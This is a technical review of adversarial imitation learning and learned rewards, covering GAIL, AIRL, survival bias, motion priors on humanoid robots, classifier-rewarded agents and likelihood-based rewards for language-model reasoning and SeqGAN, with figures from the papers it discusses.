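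These theorems all assume that the expert's behaviour and the true reward stay fixed throughout training, so they don't cover people who react to the policy. The true reward changes when a listener tires of two repeated chords, or when a user stops sending hearts to a chatbot that keeps asking for them. Even a reward model that exactly matched their earlier preferences would then be out of date.

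## Experiments in simulated robot control

In simulated robot control, the expert and the true reward stay fixed throughout training. Researchers can check the result against that reward and repeat a run thousands of times with different settings, so they can trace a failure to its cause. However, these experiments are narrow. They involve no language, and their tasks, such as running forward, already have a formula for the reward, so they can't show whether a learned reward captures a human goal that has no formula.

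### Imitation from a few demonstrations

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small errors lead the robot into states that the expert never visited, where the policy has no examples to go on and makes larger errors. GAIL also takes account of which states the policy reaches. Ho and Ermon describe a policy by its occupancy measure,

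ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × [ P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + … ]

which counts how often the policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits counting for less. No two policies share an occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the expert's has copied the expert.

A discriminator network gives similar scores to similar movements, so it can learn from a few recordings without penalising every movement they lack. Ho and Ermon proved that the loss of a perfect discriminator can be used to calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and the demonstrator's, which is zero only when the two match. Each discriminator step therefore improves the estimate of this divergence, and each policy step is meant to reduce it.

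"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" reports tests of GAIL on nine tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid run, where the state consists of 376 numbers. The experts were policies trained on the true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average true returns for the six harder tasks, using the smallest number of demonstrations tried.

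| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | GAIL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4 | 4,463 | 4,516 | −494 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 3,614 | 51 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 4,878 | 32 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 3,187 | 1,612 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 10,201 | 1,397 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4 | −67 | −11 |

The exception is Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. GAIL did worse there than random actions, which score −43. With 11 demonstrations, it matched behavioural cloning.

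These results show what GAIL can achieve but not how reliably. Ho and Ermon retrained from seven random starting points only on Reacher and the three easiest tasks. For the other five, they trained only once and averaged over 50 episodes, which doesn't measure the variation between training runs. On Reacher, with four demonstrations, the standard deviation was 89. GAIL also needed 25 million simulated steps for the ant and 75 million for the humanoid, about as many as training an expert on the true reward.

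### What AIRL changed

GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward, since D is 0.5 everywhere once imitation succeeds. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed AIRL to recover a reward that can train a new policy in a changed environment. They built the policy's own action probability into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a | s) )

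Only f is learned. The reward is the logit, log D − log(1 − D), which here equals f − log π(a | s). When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5, but f still varies because it equals the log of the expert's action probability.

Used as a reward, this f would only teach a new policy to repeat the expert's actions, which may be wrong if a wall has moved. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

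f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The h terms capture "shaping", which changes the reward for individual steps without changing which policy is best, so g is left to represent the goal. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward up to a constant.

To test this, the team learned a reward, g, from a simulated four-legged ant, then shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs and trained a new policy on g. Under the new policy, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs. The policy scored 130 on average over five runs, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's original policy. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because its policy was not retrained on the new body.

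AIRL was not noticeably better than GAIL at ordinary imitation. It scored 1,239 to GAIL's 1,359 on the unmodified ant and 1,840 to GAIL's 1,643 on half-cheetah. Fu and colleagues also tested an older design whose discriminator classified whole trajectories. This design failed on every task except the pendulum because the discriminator overfitted and gave the policy little to learn from.

### Survival bias

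Many of these tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, which has the same effect on the return as giving every later step a reward of zero. Falling therefore lowers the return if those rewards would have been positive and raises it if they would have been negative.

Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing from the demonstrations and its output D is always 0.5. With the reward −log(1 − D), each step earns 0.693. Ignoring discounting, a robot that falls after 20 steps collects 14, and one that stays up for 1,000 collects 693. With the reward log D, each step earns −0.693, so the totals are −14 and −693, and the robot gets the higher total by falling.

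In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for the hopper, a one-legged robot, using the reward −log(1 − D) with D fixed at 0.5. The policy reached about a third of the expert's return and beat behavioural cloning without using any demonstrations. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

The same bias is harmful when the expert finishes quickly. In an example from the paper, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. Another policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. A perfect discriminator trained on both policies gives a reward of 0.69 for the move from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns a total of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's route.

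Updating the discriminator does not solve this. If the policy makes n detours on average, the reward for reaching the goal rises to log(2 + n). But finishing immediately is worthwhile only once that reward exceeds about 34.5, which would require about 10¹⁵ detours.

The logit reward can be positive or negative, but early in training nearly all the rewards are negative because the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's clumsy movements from the expert's. At D = 0.1, the reward is −2.20 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues found that policies often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

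They had the discriminator also score what happens after an episode ends. When an episode terminates, the robot enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator trains on absorbing states from both the expert's episodes and the policy's. The absorbing state looks expert-like and earns a high reward if the expert finishes quickly and the policy is slower, but it earns a low reward if the policy falls and the expert never does. In the three-state example, with visits discounted, the direct route now earns 70.0 and the detour 69.0.

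Discriminator-Actor-Critic was tested on a simulated Kuka robot arm, which had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. A person gave the demonstrations using a virtual-reality controller. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the policy failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic quickly learned to imitate the person. The method also reuses old experience from a replay buffer, which cut the number of simulated steps by a factor of about ten on average.

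*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) questions how much survival bias matters in practice. With PPO and five demonstrations, agents trained on the positive reward −log(1 − D) scored 1.007 on the hopper, on a scale where the expert scores 1, while agents trained on log D or the logit scored −0.004. On half-cheetah, where a fall does not end the episode, agents scored about 1.1 with all eight reward formulas. Wang concluded that the positive reward is good enough for typical tasks and that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagine.

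The same results support the opposite interpretation. The formulas differed most on tasks that mainly require staying upright, so the positive reward may have succeeded there because of its bias. Performance also depended on the learning algorithm. On a two-legged walker, the logit reward did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, which learns from a replay buffer.

### Half a million agents

New imitation methods usually change several things at once, including details that the papers never mention. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues at Google tried to separate the effects of these changes in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). They wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable design choices and used it to train more than 500,000 agents.

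Five of the ten tasks were locomotion tasks: half-cheetah, hopper, walker, ant and humanoid. In three more, a simulated five-fingered hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. The demonstrations for these eight tasks came from trained agents. The remaining two were the door and hammer tasks again, with human demonstrations. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every 20th step kept.

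The team sampled each setting independently at random so that they could see the effect of one choice across thousands of combinations. They used a preliminary sweep of more than 120,000 agents to rule out clearly poor settings, then trained more than 250,000 agents in the main sweep. Each agent's score was its true return averaged over ten points in training, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the expert scored 1.

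For each option, the team reported the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly what an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations. This is a fair way to compare designs after tuning, but it doesn't show how often training collapses because it leaves out the weaker 95% of runs.

The results confirmed the survival bias. On the five tasks with episodes of varying length, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards when there was no absorbing state, but this advantage disappeared when one was added. The logit then did best on every task with demonstrations from trained agents, and log D was only slightly worse.

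A fourth reward, from the FAIRL method, performed much worse than the others. It equals −h × exp(h), where h is the logit, so it is 0.03 at h = −5 and −742 at h = 5. The team suspected that such extreme values caused the poor performance, and capping them helped considerably.

Observation normalisation had one of the largest effects, though it is not specific to imitation learning. It rescales each input, such as a joint angle or a speed, to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It often mattered more than the reward formula or the learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

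The discriminator's learning rate mattered a great deal when nothing else restrained the discriminator. Without a regulariser, the best rate was 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's rate of 0.0001 to 0.0003. The same was true with two regularisers that change only the loss. One is an entropy bonus for uncertain outputs, and the other is PUGAIL, which allows for some of the policy's samples being as good as the expert's. With other regularisers, the learning rate made little difference. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a very low rate acts as a regulariser. That fits the theory of saturation, since a slow discriminator takes longer to separate the policy's samples perfectly from the expert's.

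Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply each layer's output can change, was the best regulariser overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse. Dropout and weight decay are standard methods for preventing overfitting, but the team had never seen them used in adversarial imitation. On the four easiest tasks, tuned agents did very well without any regulariser, so these tasks are a poor test of whether a stabilising method works. Much of the earlier work had used only these tasks.

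Starting GAIL from a cloned policy usually gave only a small benefit in the Google experiments, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up training considerably. The policy started out far better than random but quickly got worse because its updates relied on a randomly initialized discriminator and value model. A new value model would be just as unreliable with a hand-written reward, so the learned reward explains only part of the decline.

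### Human demonstrations

Some of these rankings reversed when the demonstrations came from people. On the door and hammer tasks, −log(1 − D) did better than the logit. Giving the discriminator only the states, without the expert's actions, also became the better choice. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger regularisation helped more than they did with demonstrations from trained agents.

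Orsini and colleagues suggest that the best reward changed because the simulated hand could not match the varying lengths of the human demonstrations. People paused to think and stopped when they considered the task done, while the hand always acted for exactly 200 steps. With the logit reward, the penalty for this unavoidable mismatch has no limit. The penalty is −6.9 at D = 0.001 and −13.8 at D = 0.000001. The reward −log(1 − D) instead approaches zero as D falls.

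This result is consistent with the failure of −log(1 − D) on the Kuka arm, because survival bias arises only when episodes can end early, and the hand's episodes could not. Two tasks are too few to show which reward suits human demonstrations in general, and some of the hammer demonstrations may have been failures. But the reversal is a good reason to doubt rankings based only on synthetic experts, and most of the evidence from locomotion is of this kind.

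### The case for avoiding discriminators

In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) recommended trying methods without a discriminator first. They compared seven methods on four locomotion tasks, giving each method the same tuning budget of 20 trials. The table shows average true returns over five random seeds.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
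|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| RED | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |
| PPO on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |

GMMIL, the best of the newer methods, rewards an action for resembling the expert's behaviour and, optionally, for differing from the policy's own. It measures similarity with a fixed formula instead of a trained network. RED and DRIL use frozen rewards. RED gives a high reward where a network trained on the expert's data makes small errors, and DRIL does so where several cloned policies agree.

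The results support GMMIL and behavioural cloning more than they support avoiding discriminators in general. On half-cheetah, RED and DRIL did worse than GAIL even though their rewards stayed fixed during training. When GMMIL includes the penalty for resembling the policy's own behaviour, its reward also changes as the policy learns. GMMIL used 14.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.6 for GAIL.

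The Google findings suggest that the comparison put GAIL at a disadvantage. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank used PPO throughout, left out the absorbing state and replaced GAIL's usual reward with the logit. On the hopper, Wang found that PPO with the logit failed completely, while PPO with GAIL's usual reward matched the expert. GAIL's score of 13 may therefore be due more to combining PPO with the logit than to any general weakness of adversarial training. On the walker, PPO reached only about half the demonstrations' return even with the true reward, so the learned reward can't be the only cause of the low scores there.

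The advice may still make sense for someone who can run only 20 trials. The Google team's scores correspond to about 13 trials, but the team had first learned which settings to avoid by training more than 120,000 agents. Behavioural cloning finished training in 18 seconds, compared with 44 minutes for GAIL, so trying it first takes little time.

### Motion priors on humanoid robots

Since 2021, much of the work on adversarial imitation has combined it with a task reward. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced adversarial motion priors for animated characters. A hand-written reward specifies what the character should do, such as walking to a target, and a discriminator trained on motion-capture clips provides a second reward for natural movement. In the experiments, each reward had a weight of 0.5. The discriminator receives pairs of successive states without actions, because the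 clips do not include the forces that would move a simulated body.

Peng and colleagues described adversarial reinforcement learning as highly unstable and added several safeguards. Their discriminator outputs a score d instead of a probability and trains towards 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the character's. The style reward is

reward = max( 0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)² )

which is 1 at d = 1, 0.75 at d = 0 and 0 at d = −1. A replay buffer keeps the discriminator from overfitting to the latest movements. Peng and colleagues also found a gradient penalty crucial. The reward is never negative, and most episodes end if the character falls, so survival bias helps to keep the character on its feet.

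Motion priors now work on physical humanoids. *DAMP* (2026) combines a motion prior with a method for estimating the robot's state from its sensors. In 20 trials for each terrain and difficulty level, it outperformed versions with parts removed. The robot also completed the 100-metre obstacle course at the World Humanoid Robot Games 2025. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found AMP to be the strongest of the existing methods they tested. Their own discriminator scores balance and contact forces instead of how the movement looks. At the same 80% recovery rate, it let the robot withstand a push 16.7% stronger than AMP did, and it cut recovery time by 47.9%.

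Tests on a robot evaluate only the finished policy, so they reveal little about how many earlier training runs failed. Some designers still worry about instability. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains a walking policy for the Atlas R1 robot, avoids adversarial training and cites the instability of that method as one reason.

*PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the training problems to the demonstrations. Engineers have to adapt recorded human motion to a robot's proportions, which can leave the feet sliding or sinking into the floor. The discriminator can use these flaws to identify the demonstrations. When it does, no physically possible movement can pass as one, and the discriminator saturates early in training.

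One solution is to train two policies at once. One follows the recorded motion as closely as the simulated physics allows, and the other performs the task. The discriminator compares the two policies' movements, so everything it compares obeys the same physics. In simulation, the discriminator's scores converged without saturating early. On a 42-kilogram PM01 humanoid, the task policy climbed boxes, recovered from disturbances and did a flip.

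This design still reflects the older findings. Zhang and colleagues use the logit as the reward but shift and clip it to keep it from falling below zero, because negative rewards can shorten episodes. They also use a gradient penalty and set the discriminator's learning rate to twice the task policy's, which agrees with the Google result that a discriminator regularised in this way does not need a low learning rate.

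In the robot tests, only the task policy received the discriminator's reward. The method can also reward the tracking policy for resembling the task policy, but if these rewards are too strong, the two policies may move alike without either completing its task.

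## Experiments on agents rewarded by their own classifier

Li and colleagues studied systems in which a classifier rewards the policy that gathers its observations. They found that training is unstable even though both models do better when the classifier is right. These systems lack the conflict that is an obvious possible cause of instability in adversarial imitation, where the discriminator does well when it can tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's and the policy does well when it can't.

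Training an agent on rewards from its own classifier is called Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning. One example is hard visual attention, where the agent searches for a digit through a small moving window. Another is unsupervised skill discovery, where the policy's only task is to act so that the classifier can identify its skill label. The setting also includes robotic active vision, where a robot chooses its viewpoint, for example to count objects that may hide one another.

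Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, describe skill discovery as a cooperative communication game in which the policy's trajectory is a message and the classifier tries to decode it. The two models share one objective, the mutual information between the label and what the policy observes:

average of [ log P(label | observations) − log P(label) ]

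The true P(label | observations) is unknown, so designers use the classifier's estimate to compute the log reward. When the classifier is imperfect, the average reward is lower than the true mutual information.

### How a weak classifier and a weak policy hold each other back

Suppose the hidden digit is a 7 and both models are untrained. The policy moves its window at random and the window mostly lands on clutter, so the classifier has to learn what a 7 looks like from patches that contain no 7. Its confidence in the right label stays near 0.1, the chance level for ten digits, and varies for reasons unrelated to the digit. It might give the right label 0.08 when the window lands on a stroke of the 7 and 0.12 when it lands on empty background. The policy update then makes the policy more likely to move the window to the background, which makes the classifier's next batch of training data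 worse.

Training gets unstuck if enough windows happen to land on digits. The classifier improves slightly and starts giving higher rewards for informative windows, and it and the agent improve together. When this happens can depend on chance.

A stronger classifier should therefore help, so the advice to slow down the discriminator doesn't apply here. That advice makes sense in some adversarial systems, where a discriminator that becomes too strong can saturate.

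*Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) describes the same problem in robots, calling it a dead loop. At first the robot moves in much the same way whatever its skill label, so the labels in the classifier's training data are close to random. The classifier therefore can't distinguish the skills, and the reward doesn't push the policy to vary its behaviour.

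### The penalty for exploring

When the policy reaches a new state, even a good classifier has no training data for it and usually gives the right skill a low probability. The policy then receives little reward and learns to avoid that state, even if reaching it would have made the skill easy to identify. Strouse and colleagues call this pessimistic exploration.

A low score can therefore mean two different things. If several skills end in the same state, nobody could tell them apart there, and the policy needs to change. If the state is new, the classifier only needs more data. Strouse and colleagues separate the two cases by training several classifiers from different random starting points and paying the policy a bonus when they disagree:

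bonus = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The method is called DISDAIN, short for "discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward". With two skills and two classifiers, the bonus is zero if both classifiers give each skill a probability of 0.5, because the two entropies are equal. If one classifier gives 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction is still 0.5 for each skill, but the bonus is 0.37.

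The team tested the DISDAIN bonus in a grid of four rooms with 104 positions. The agent started in a corner, took 20 steps per episode and could reach 103 of the positions. It had 128 skill labels. The team measured success by the effective number of skills, which is 2 to the power of the average log reward in bits. Agents without the bonus never exceeded 30 skills and barely left the first room. Agents with it learned about three times as many, and the best seeds reached about 90. Training several classifiers without giving the agent the bonus helped only a little.

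A simpler bonus that rewarded rarely visited positions worked about as well in the four rooms. But it requires counting visits to every position, which is impractical for video games played from pixels. On 57 Atari games, DISDAIN increased the number of skills, while random network distillation, a popular novelty bonus for large environments, did not help significantly. Strouse and colleagues suggest that random network distillation suits fixed rewards better than a reward that changes during training.

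In the four rooms, DISDAIN slowed learning and increased the variation between runs, because the agent had to learn a second value function for the bonus. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) adds that the bonus for a region disappears once a few skills have visited it, because the classifiers' predictions there then agree. The remaining skills no longer receive a bonus for going there.

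### How the reward formula changes the noise

Li and colleagues left the classifier alone and changed the formula that turns its confidence into a reward. Let p be the probability that an ideal classifier would give the right label, and let p + δ be the real classifier's estimate. For any smooth function g, the reward is

reward = g(p + δ) − g(chance)

The reward noise is g(p + δ) − g(p). For small errors, a Taylor expansion gives

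noise ≈ g′(p) δ + ½ g″(p) δ²

If δ has a mean of zero and a variance of v, then

bias ≈ ½ g″(p) v
variance ≈ g′(p)² v

For the log reward, g′ is 1/p and g″ is −1/p², so both the bias and the variance grow quickly as p approaches zero. For the linear reward g(p) = p, the bias is zero and the variance is v at every p. In the table, the classifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, so v is 0.0004.

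| Reward | p | Bias | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Log | 0.80 | −0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.025 |
| Linear | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Linear | 0.80 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The variance of the log reward is 256 times as large at 0.05 as at 0.8. Early in training most observations are uninformative, so most rewards come from the low end, where the variance is high.

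A large variance isn't harmful in itself, because the log also stretches the differences that the policy should learn from. For two poor observations, with p at 0.05 and 0.07, the rewards differ by about 0.7 times the noise under either formula. The linear reward helps when a batch mixes poor observations with good ones. For p at 0.05 and 0.8, the rewards differ by 27 times the noise with the linear formula but only 7 times with the log. With the log, errors on the poor observations partly obscure the reliable signal from the good ones.

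The formula that Li and colleagues proposed is the clipped linear reward:

reward = max( confidence in the right label − chance, 0 )

With ten digits, a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.7, and any confidence of 0.1 or less earns nothing. The log reward for a confidence of 0.001 would be −4.6, and it has no lower limit. Clipping gives all below-chance scores the same reward, which removes differences that often come from the mistakes of an untrained classifier. It also adds some bias to the linear reward. At chance level, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 make the average reward 0.008 instead of zero.

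The assumption that errors average to zero is doubtful for an untrained classifier. If a new classifier gives every digit 0.1, it is wrong by −0.7 every time the correct value is 0.8. Pessimistic exploration is also a systematic error. Even random errors can bias the linear reward, because neural classifiers compute probabilities from unbounded scores called logits, and errors that average to zero in the logits may not do so in the probabilities. If the errors average to zero in the log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then at p = 0.05 the linear reward has a bias of about +0.005 and the log reward has a bias of about −0.006. The variance result is more robust, since the log always multiplies the spread of small errors by 1/p.

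### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested whether noise was to blame by rewarding a new policy with the classifier from a finished training run instead of one that was still learning. (They call this swap "reward hacking", though the policy isn't exploiting the reward.) Policies learned better from the finished classifier's rewards, which supports the noise explanation. But a finished classifier also stays fixed, in addition to making smaller errors. The experiment therefore shows that the still-learning classifier hindered learning, but not how much of the effect came from noise and how much from the classifier changing during training.

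The main experiments covered all three problems. The attention task used Cluttered MNIST, in which a handwritten digit sits among fragments of other digits. Skill discovery used the four rooms with 128 skills, and the active-vision task was object counting. The experiments compared the clipped linear reward with the log reward, a log reward clipped at zero, DISDAIN, and an accuracy reward given only when the classifier's top prediction is correct.

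The clipped linear reward made training faster and more stable, and it produced better final policies. The most informative comparison is with the clipped log reward, which also ignores below-chance scores. The clipped log reward did worse, so clipping can't account for the whole improvement. The accuracy reward stays between 0 and 1 but discards the classifier's confidence, so a probability just over one half for the right digit gets the same reward as near certainty.

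The gain was largest in the four rooms, where there are the most classes. An untrained classifier gives each of N labels a probability of about 1/N. The slope of the log at that point is N, so the log multiplies errors in the probability by 10 for ten digits and by 128 for 128 skills. The full range of the log reward grows much more slowly, from 2.3 to 4.9. Relative to each reward's range, an error at chance level is therefore about 4 times as large with the log reward as with the linear reward for ten classes, and about 26 times as large for 128.

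Noise may not be the only reason, because the two formulas also penalize exploration by different amounts. Suppose four skills end in the same position, so a perfect classifier gives each 0.25. One of them could try a new position, where it earns nothing at first but might eventually be the only skill there.

| Reward with 128 skills | Sharing a position with three others | Alone in a position | Share of the maximum given up by leaving |
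|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 3.47 | 4.85 | 71% |
| Clipped linear | 0.24 | 0.99 | 24% |

With the log reward, the skill already receives most of the maximum reward in a shared position, so it gains little by leaving. The linear reward for a shared position is small, so the skill loses less by leaving and gains more if it succeeds. This difference arises even without classifier error. It would explain why changing the formula can compete with a bonus designed for exploration, but Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of noise.

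Li and colleagues also ran only three seeds per condition, too few to estimate how often training fails, and all three tasks are small. They name reinforcement learning from human feedback as another instance of their setting but did not test it. Their formula has no direct equivalent there because a preference score isn't the probability of a known label and has no chance level to subtract. The reward model is also usually frozen, so there is no feedback loop between two learners.

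Results from robot imitation are partly similar. With human demonstrations, GAIL's usual reward did better than the logit, and that reward is nearly linear in D when D is small.

### Language models that score their own reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have compared linear and log rewards on language models that reason before answering. The reward is computed from the probability that the model gives to a reference answer after reasoning. Reasoning takes the place of moving a window, and one network serves as both policy and classifier. The network has already learned from a large amount of text, so its early scores are much better than those of a classifier trained from scratch. These experiments are therefore a better test of the reward formula than of the loop between two untrained models.

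The simplest version uses the probability of the correct answer as the reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) shows that, when there is only one correct way to write the answer, this reward has the same objective as sampling an answer and checking it, but with less variance. If the reasoning leads to the right answer 80% of the time, checking a sampled answer gives a reward of 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.16, while the probability reward is always 0.8.

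*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that closely resembles the clipped linear one. It averages the probabilities the model gives to the tokens (words or word pieces) in the reference answer, subtracts the average the model would give without reasoning, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The average without reasoning takes the place of the chance level. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 53.6 on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for the same model trained with rule-based checks.

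The gain came mostly from averaging the token probabilities. When Yu and colleagues instead multiplied them to get the likelihood of the whole answer, the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5. Multiplying makes the reward depend heavily on the least likely token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

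Removing the subtraction and the clip lowered performance by 2.7 points. The score without reasoning is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels out if training compares each answer with the group's average. In that case the clip would account for the whole drop, which would be modest support for Li and colleagues' design.

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) concluded in favour of the log. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems with short answers and on tasks with long ones, such as proofs. The table gives some of their Llama results. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference text, so lower is better. Before training, it was 3.62 on proofs.

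| Measure | Checked answer | Probability | Average token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, most likely answer (% correct) | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH, sampled answer (% correct) | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.7 |
| Proofs, perplexity | – | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 |

On short answers, the choice of reward hardly mattered when the model gave its most likely answer, but the log probability did worst when the model sampled an answer. On proofs, the model learned nothing when the reward was the plain probability. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Raising every token to 0.95 increases that to 0.006, still almost no reward, while the log probability rises from −10.5 to −5.1. The training method subtracted the average of the other answers' rewards but did not divide by their spread, so tiny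 rewards produced tiny updates.

At low probabilities, the linear formula suppresses real progress as well as noise. Li and colleagues' tasks have at most 128 labels, so the probability of the right one starts near 0.008 at worst, and a few lucky observations can raise it. The probability of a long proof starts many orders of magnitude lower.

Average token probability, a bounded reward, came within 0.03 of log-probability in perplexity on every long-answer test, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues call log-probability the only reward that works in every setting. On proofs, the Llama model trained with log-probability only matched the perplexity of a model trained directly on the reference answers, and its reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. In the untrained models, longer reasoning went with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, so the reward initially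 favoured shorter reasoning. On the mathematics problems, the reasoning became shorter and then recovered. These results come from two seeds.

Clipping has also helped in a task that takes several turns. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions. The reward after each turn was the rise in the model's own log-probability of the secret word, or zero if the log-probability fell. Of the ways they tried to scale this reward, clipping at zero gave the most stable training and the best results. The 4-billion-parameter model found 33.7% of the secret words, compared with 24.4% when most of its reward depended on the final outcome. Training collapsed when the per-turn reward was weighted too heavily.

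Clipping the reward on every turn creates a loophole. If the model's belief in the right word doubles, halves and doubles again, the model is rewarded for both doublings even though its belief has only doubled overall. The team also penalized extra turns and repeated questions, which reduces the gain from this loophole.

*IG-Search* (2026) rewards a model for useful web searches. The reward for a search is the log-probability of the reference answer given the documents found, minus a baseline, which is the answer's average log-probability given random documents and is measured again for each search. A search whose documents help no more than random ones earns about zero, which is what the chance term was meant to achieve.

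*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest language-model counterpart to skill discovery. It puts a strategy number from 1 to 5 in the prompt and rewards answers that are more likely under that number than under the average of all five. This reward is computed exactly from the model's own probabilities, so there is no separate classifier that could be undertrained or noisy. On school mathematics problems, adding this reward to a correctness reward increased the gain in problems solved within several attempts from 3.8 to 7.0 points for a Qwen model and from 2.8 to 3.6 for a Llama model.

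By contrast, a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 5.2 points from the correctness reward alone but lost 9.8 when the strategy reward was added. Shah and colleagues suspect that its small size and heavy earlier training caused the loss, but they list the sources of instability as an open question. They also exclude runs in which correctness did not improve or the strategy reward stayed near zero from the gains they report for the other two models. Some runs failed even though the reward contained no classifier error, so reward noise of the kind Li and colleagues analysed can't be the only cause of failure when a policy and its reward change together.

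## Experiments on text generators rewarded by a discriminator

When a discriminator rewards a text generator, the policy and discriminator have opposing objectives, unlike in Li and colleagues' cooperative systems. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) trained such a pair with a policy gradient, and other researchers adopted the design for dialogue and later for live music. It became less popular for text generation when ordinary language models turned out to do better, but has recently returned as a way to make small chat models imitate large ones.

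### SeqGAN

The generator in SeqGAN gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, then randomly draws one. Suppose it draws "river", which had a probability of 0.31. A tiny change to the generator's parameters might raise that to 0.32, but the word is still "river" and the discriminator's score stays the same. A larger change can cause a different word to be drawn, and then the score jumps. The derivative of the score is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to train the generator.

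A policy gradient needs only the score. But SeqGAN's discriminator could judge only complete sequences, and one score for a whole sentence doesn't show which word spoiled it. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by rollouts, in which the generator finishes a partial sentence several times by sampling:

value of word t = average of D over N sampled completions of the first t words

The last word needs no completions, so its value is D for the sentence. If four completions of "The river" score 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the value of "river" is their average, 0.6. If the next word is "of" and the completions then average only 0.2, "of" gets a value of 0.2 and "river" keeps its 0.6. The method is slow because, with 16 completions per word, a 20-word sentence requires 304 completions.

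The generator first trained with maximum likelihood, the standard way to train a language model, which maximises the probability of each next word in the human text. The discriminator then learned to recognise the generator's output, and after that the two models took turns training.

In the first experiment, a network with random parameters, called the oracle, generated 10,000 sequences of 20 symbols to stand in for human text as training data. The oracle also scored the generator's sequences by the average negative log-probability it assigned to them, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, compared with 9.04 for the same generator trained only by maximum likelihood and 8.95 for a version rewarded by BLEU, a fixed formula that counts how many short word sequences in a text also occur in reference texts.

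Stability depended on the balance between generator and discriminator updates. When the generator was updated many times for each round of discriminator training, the score improved quickly and then became unstable. Yu and colleagues attributed this to the discriminator falling behind and giving misleading rewards. Making more passes through the discriminator's training data reduced the problem, and training was stable when the generator trained for only one epoch before the next discriminator update. Giving the discriminator several fresh sets of generated sequences in each round also improved the results.

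This is consistent with the robot-control results of Orsini and colleagues. They found that a low learning rate mattered mainly for unregularised discriminators, and SeqGAN regularised its discriminator with dropout and weight decay.

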